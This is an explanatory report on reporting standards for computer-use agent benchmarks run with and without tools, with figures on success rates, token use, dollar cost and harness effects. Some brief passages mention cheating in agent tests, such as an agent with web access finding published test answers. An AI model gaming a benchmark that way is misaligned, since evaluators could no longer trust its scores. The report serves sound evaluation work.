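| Results | Success overall and by application, with the number of tasks fixed and broken | Successes for every task, and causes of failure |
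| Effort | Steps, input tokens and output tokens | Dollar cost and time |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs, and an interval for the difference | Separate intervals for these tasks and for similar new ones |
| Versions | Model, benchmark release, task subset, harness and date | Public code and complete recordings |

Apart from the second set of runs, a developer already has most of the information the minimum requires. The fuller standard takes extra work, such as writing tasks or reviewing recordings.

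A report should describe the permitted actions precisely, because people use "GUI-only" loosely. *LongHorizon-Harness* describes the main official baselines on OSWorld 2.0 as typically relying only on GUI actions. Yet about a quarter of the actions in *OSWorld 2.0* were terminal commands, which the agents could probably type into a terminal window or run through Python.

Readers need to know how the developer restricted tools. The developer could remove the terminal from the virtual machine, reject some kinds of code, or forbid commands in the prompt, which is the weakest method. In advice on cheating in agent tests, NIST recommends that each benchmark have standard rules on what agents may and may not do. Such rules would also make results easier to compare.

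A report should give tool use as a plain count over all tasks, including those the agent failed. OSWorld-MCP's Tool Invocation Rate is not such a count. Even a plain count doesn't show whether the calls worked.

With one run per setting, it is enough to report how many tasks the tools fixed and how many they broke. With five runs, an agent may pass a task twice without tools and four times with them, so a file with the number of successes per task in each setting is more useful. For 309 tasks and two settings, the file would hold 618 numbers. Readers could use it to calculate their own intervals, or to drop tasks whose checkers later turn out to be wrong.

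Comparing the causes of failure with and without tools could help explain a gain. Dong and colleagues classified 122 genuine failures from five benchmarks. Poor checking or use of feedback caused 39.3%, poor planning 35.2%, and errors in carrying out actions 13.9%. If tools help mainly by replacing difficult clicks, errors in carrying out actions should cause fewer failures when the agent has tools. The classification is fairly rough, because the two AI models that reviewed the runs agreed only moderately on the causes.

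In 29.5% of the genuine failures, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". This cause of failure might be easy to detect, because a program could search recordings for repeated actions followed by identical screenshots. Dong and colleagues propose this check but haven't tested it, and it might wrongly flag an agent waiting for a page to load.

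Recordings should include the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, the two AI reviewers changed their verdicts on 12 and 13 of the 150 runs. The reviewers also found fewer cases in which a checker had rejected a correct result: 8 instead of 14 for one, and 6 instead of 10 for the other.

A model's name doesn't fully identify what a developer tested. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change its abilities. It therefore recommends recording the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings.

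### How should a report measure cost?

Token counts work well for comparing two settings of one model, but different models split text into tokens differently, and their tokens have different prices. Dong and colleagues recommend two figures in dollars. The cost per attempt is total spending divided by the number of attempts, and the cost per success is total spending divided by the number of verified successes. Spending should cover the model, the tool calls, the virtual machines and the checking.

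Input tokens per attempt and per success can move in opposite directions, as they did in Fan and colleagues' results. Offering tools raised the reasoning version's input per attempt by about 8%, from 313,100 to 337,100 tokens. But that version also succeeded more often with tools, so its input per success fell from about 1.03 million tokens to 0.98 million. The non-reasoning version succeeded less often with tools, and its input rose by 10% per attempt and 43% per success.

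*OSWorld 2.0* gives the approximate cost per attempt. Dividing by the binary success rate gives the cost per completed task:

| Model | Setting | Binary score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | $76.10 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | $33.60 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | $35.80 | $258 |
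| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | $2.40 | $52 |

Sending actions in groups lowered Opus 4.8's cost per attempt by 5% and its cost per completed task by 15%. Cost per completed task is useful only alongside the success rate. MiniMax M3 has by far the lowest cost per completed task, but it completed only about five of the 108 tasks, and spending more on repeated attempts might not get it through the others.

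Prices also change, and readers can't recalculate costs reported only in dollars, so token counts belong in the minimum report. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 2,400 problems in scientific research, calculates every agent's cost from its recorded model use and one frozen price list, and recalculates all the costs whenever the list changes. It counts discounts for text that a provider has already processed and stored, but not discounts for slower service.

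A model with a lower price per token can cost more to run overall. Bragg and colleagues tested two models that cost 3 to 25 times less per token than OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Agents using the cheaper models often took more steps or got stuck in loops, and ended up costing twice as much.

These figures exclude the cost of building the tools, which may hardly matter for a company with a million similar requests but could be most of the total for one with a hundred.

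The time a task takes depends heavily on the harness and the hardware. The OSWorld 2.0 harness waits three seconds after each action, so an agent that takes 190 single steps spends about nine and a half minutes waiting. A tool call that replaces ten clicks saves 27 seconds of waiting, however fast the model is. A report should state the length of these pauses and the hardware used along with the time.

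For tasks with a deadline, Dong and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on hardware. Suppose an agent has *R* chances to look and act while a link is available, and it clicks the link on chance *r*. Its score is (*R* − *r* + 1)/*R*, or zero if it misses the link. An agent that clicks on the second of five chances scores 0.8.

### A model report

The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B is a good example because Fan and colleagues published more about it than most developers do. The table fills in the parts of the standard that their paper covers.

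| Item | In the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether a model uses the tools it has, and whether they help | |
| Tasks | 309 tasks from OSWorld-MCP's no-internet list | The release of the tasks and checkers |
| Settings | GUI-only and hybrid in one harness, with 50 steps and the last four screenshots | Tools-only, and tool descriptions without working tools |
| Permitted actions | Eleven GUI operations, plus up to 18 tools at a time in the hybrid setting | Whether the agent could use a terminal through the screen |
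| Tools | 120 tools from OSWorld-MCP | How far the test tasks shaped them |
| Tools offered | A relevant tool for 230 tasks (74%) | |
| Tools used | A call on 55 tasks (17.8%), with calls making up 2.8% of all steps | How many of the 55 tasks the agent passed |
| Success | 30.5% GUI-only and 34.5% hybrid, a gain of 4.0 points | |
| Results by group | Success in ten groups of applications | The number of tasks in most groups |
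| Tasks fixed and broken | | Both numbers |
| Uncertainty | Five runs per setting, and a gain of more than two standard errors | An exact interval for the gain |
| Steps | Averages in a chart | Exact averages |
| Tokens | About 313,000 input tokens per task GUI-only and 337,000 hybrid | Exact output tokens |
| Cost and time | | Both |
| Public material | Code and trained models | Recordings of the runs |

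A short summary could read: "With the screen alone, the model passed 30.5% of 309 tasks. With tools available, it passed 34.5%, called a tool on 17.8% of tasks and used about 8% more input tokens. Both results are averages of five runs with a limit of 50 steps." This is enough to prevent the most likely misreading, that tool calls produced the whole gain.

The most useful missing figures are how many tasks went from failure to success, and how many from success to failure, when the agent got tools. Fan and colleagues probably have the data to calculate them, because they compared results task by task when they tested the agent with fewer screenshots. They found that only three of the 309 tasks changed decisively from success to failure. The same comparison between GUI-only and hybrid runs would supply both figures.

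A report should also state where the tools came from, which this paper doesn't do. Jia and colleagues made some of them from working solutions to OSWorld tasks, so the 4.0 points may overstate the gain on new tasks.

### What existing guidance covers

Most of these items appear in existing guidance, though usually not together. Bragg and colleagues come closest on cost and tool access, arguing that reports must account for both because an agent can improve its score by repeating a task and taking a majority vote, or by having access to better sources of information.

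Their leaderboard sorts agents into three groups by their tools. "Standard" agents use only the tools supplied with the benchmark. "Custom interface" agents may use their own tools, but only to reach an equivalent environment, such as the same collection of papers. "Fully custom" agents may use tools that go beyond that environment.

These labels make a high score easier to interpret. Asta v0, a fully custom agent, scored 53.0% at $3.40 per problem. The best agent with standard tools, which runs GPT-5 in a simple loop, scored 44.0% at $0.31. Asta v0's 9-point lead therefore came with different tools and eleven times the cost. But Asta v0 also uses a mixture of models, so readers can't tell from the labels how many of the 9 points came from its tools.

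The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from a group at Princeton, also measures cost. In August 2025, Bragg and colleagues counted 113 agents on it, but they note that it has no standard tools for controlled comparisons.

*ClawGUI* uses an evaluation system that fixes, for each model, the settings that developers often leave out of their reports, such as image resolution and prompt wording. It also publishes each model's raw answers so that others can regrade them without repeating the runs. The system reproduced 46 of 48 published scores. The two failures involved models whose developers hadn't disclosed their settings, though two cases are weak evidence that this was the cause.

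That success rate is also less impressive than it looks, because a score counted as reproduced if it was at most 2 points below the published one, or higher by any amount. The tests also mainly required models to find an item in a screenshot. An agent on a live desktop takes dozens of actions that affect one another, and the earlier results on repeated runs suggest that its scores would be harder to reproduce.

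Dong and colleagues ask benchmark developers to disclose the operating system, application versions and harness software, and to release recordings. They also ask for a clear rule on what an agent may look up, since an agent with web access might find the test answers online.

Government guidance is more general. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on testing language models and agents, with voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. The International Network still cited the initial draft when it published its own guidance in July. That guidance leaves the problems specific to agents to other works, including *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu and colleagues, the source of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist is mainly for people who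 build benchmarks, so someone who reports a score on an existing benchmark needs further guidance.

AstaBench, ClawGUI, and Dong et al. would each make a comparison between settings easier to interpret, but none requires developers to run the same agent with and without tools.

### Benchmarks that already separate the two

Developers often publish two scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions: one without tools and one with tools such as web search and code. Both scores come from the same questions, as a comparison requires. But a label like "w/ tools", which OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, doesn't show which tools the model had or how often it used them. A model with web search might also find a published answer, a problem that a spreadsheet tool doesn't create.

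According to *ClawGUI*, the phone-agent benchmark MobileWorld has separate categories for tasks that use only the GUI, tasks that use MCP tools, and tasks in which the agent must ask the user something. Separate scores for these categories are informative, but the difference between the GUI and MCP scores doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the tasks also differ.

Epoch AI's data file for OSWorld 2.0 also includes each run's step budget and estimated cost. This format would work well for comparing results with and without tools if it had a column for application tools and shell access and a code linking two runs of the same agent.

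### Is a GUI-only test artificial?

It may seem odd to forbid an agent to use a script, since few people would forbid a human assistant to use one. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, agents can use shell commands, code and web access as well as the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that graphical software is listed as the main tool for only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

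This is a good reason not to treat a GUI-only score as a measure of how useful an agent is. But the score still helps predict how well an agent will do when no tools are available, and *ClawGUI* points out that many applications have no programmatic interface. If two agents both score 80% with tools, but one scores 75% without them and the other 40%, the first will probably do much better on an unfamiliar program that has no tools.

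ClawGUI uses different settings for different purposes. Its assistant for phone users runs commands where it can and uses the screen elsewhere. ClawGUI tested its own small model on MobileWorld's 117 GUI-only tasks to measure how well it could operate a phone using only the screen, and it scored 17.1%.

### Can developers afford a second set of runs?

On long tasks, a second set of runs is expensive. At $72.40 per attempt, one run of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks costs about $7,800. Five runs in each of two settings would cost about $78,000, more than many university groups can afford.

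Shorter benchmarks and smaller models are far cheaper to run. The ten runs in the model report used about a billion input tokens, which would cost about $200 at an assumed price of 20 cents per million.

Developers can also split the runs they already do between testing with tools and testing without them. Anthropic averaged five runs for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified. Three runs with tools and two without would have cost roughly the same. If the scores varied between runs as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.0 to 1.5 points on those tasks. The comparison could then detect a gain of 4 points, but probably not one of 2.

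OSWorld 2.0 tested the Claude Opus models at five levels of reasoning effort. Replacing a middle level with a GUI-only run at the highest level would keep the number of runs the same. A developer who can't do a GUI-only run can still publish one score with a full description of the tools, but shouldn't claim that the tools improved it.

### Does one harness favor some models?

A model's measured success often depends on the harness it runs in. Bragg and colleagues found that GPT-5 did much better than earlier models in a simple loop of reasoning and action, but made several of their specialized agents worse. They suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for this kind of loop. Dong and colleagues likewise argue that the same model can seem competent in one harness and helpless in another.

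Some of this unfairness is avoidable. According to Fan and colleagues, a fair comparison requires a harness that reads actions in the model's usual format, interprets its coordinates correctly, and reliably returns the results of its actions. For example, Qwen3-VL gives positions on a grid of 1,000 units, whatever the size of the screen. A harness that treated these numbers as pixels would click in the wrong places and make tools look far more valuable than they are.

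A shared harness is less of a problem for measuring the gain from tools, because each model is compared with itself. It can still distort the gain if it suits clicking better than tool calls, or the reverse. The best remedy is to run each model with and without tools in both the shared harness and its developer's own. Claude 4 Sonnet has scores with and without tools in OSWorld-MCP's harness, but only a score without them in the official results. Running it with the same tools in the official harness would help show how much of Claude's gain came from a poor fit between model and harness.

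### What happens when the tools age?

A standard set of tools goes out of date as applications change and developers write better ones. Freezing the set keeps scores comparable, but after a few years the hybrid score may be a poor measure of how agents perform with the tools people use. Updating the set makes scores harder to compare over time, because an agent's score can rise when only its tools have improved.

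A report should give the versions of the benchmark and the tools, so that a later researcher could try to recreate the setup. *LongHorizon-Harness* gives the exact release of OSWorld 2.0 and of the software that supplied its tools. Researchers can use a frozen set of tools to track progress and the current set to test products.

When developers change a benchmark's tools, they should run a few of the same agents with both the old and new tools. New tools require new runs, whereas Bragg and colleagues can apply an updated price list to old results by arithmetic. If three agents gain 4, 5 and 6 points from the update, readers can add about 5 points to old scores when comparing them with new ones. If the gains are 0, 5 and 12 points, no single correction will work, and the developers would have to retest the older agents.
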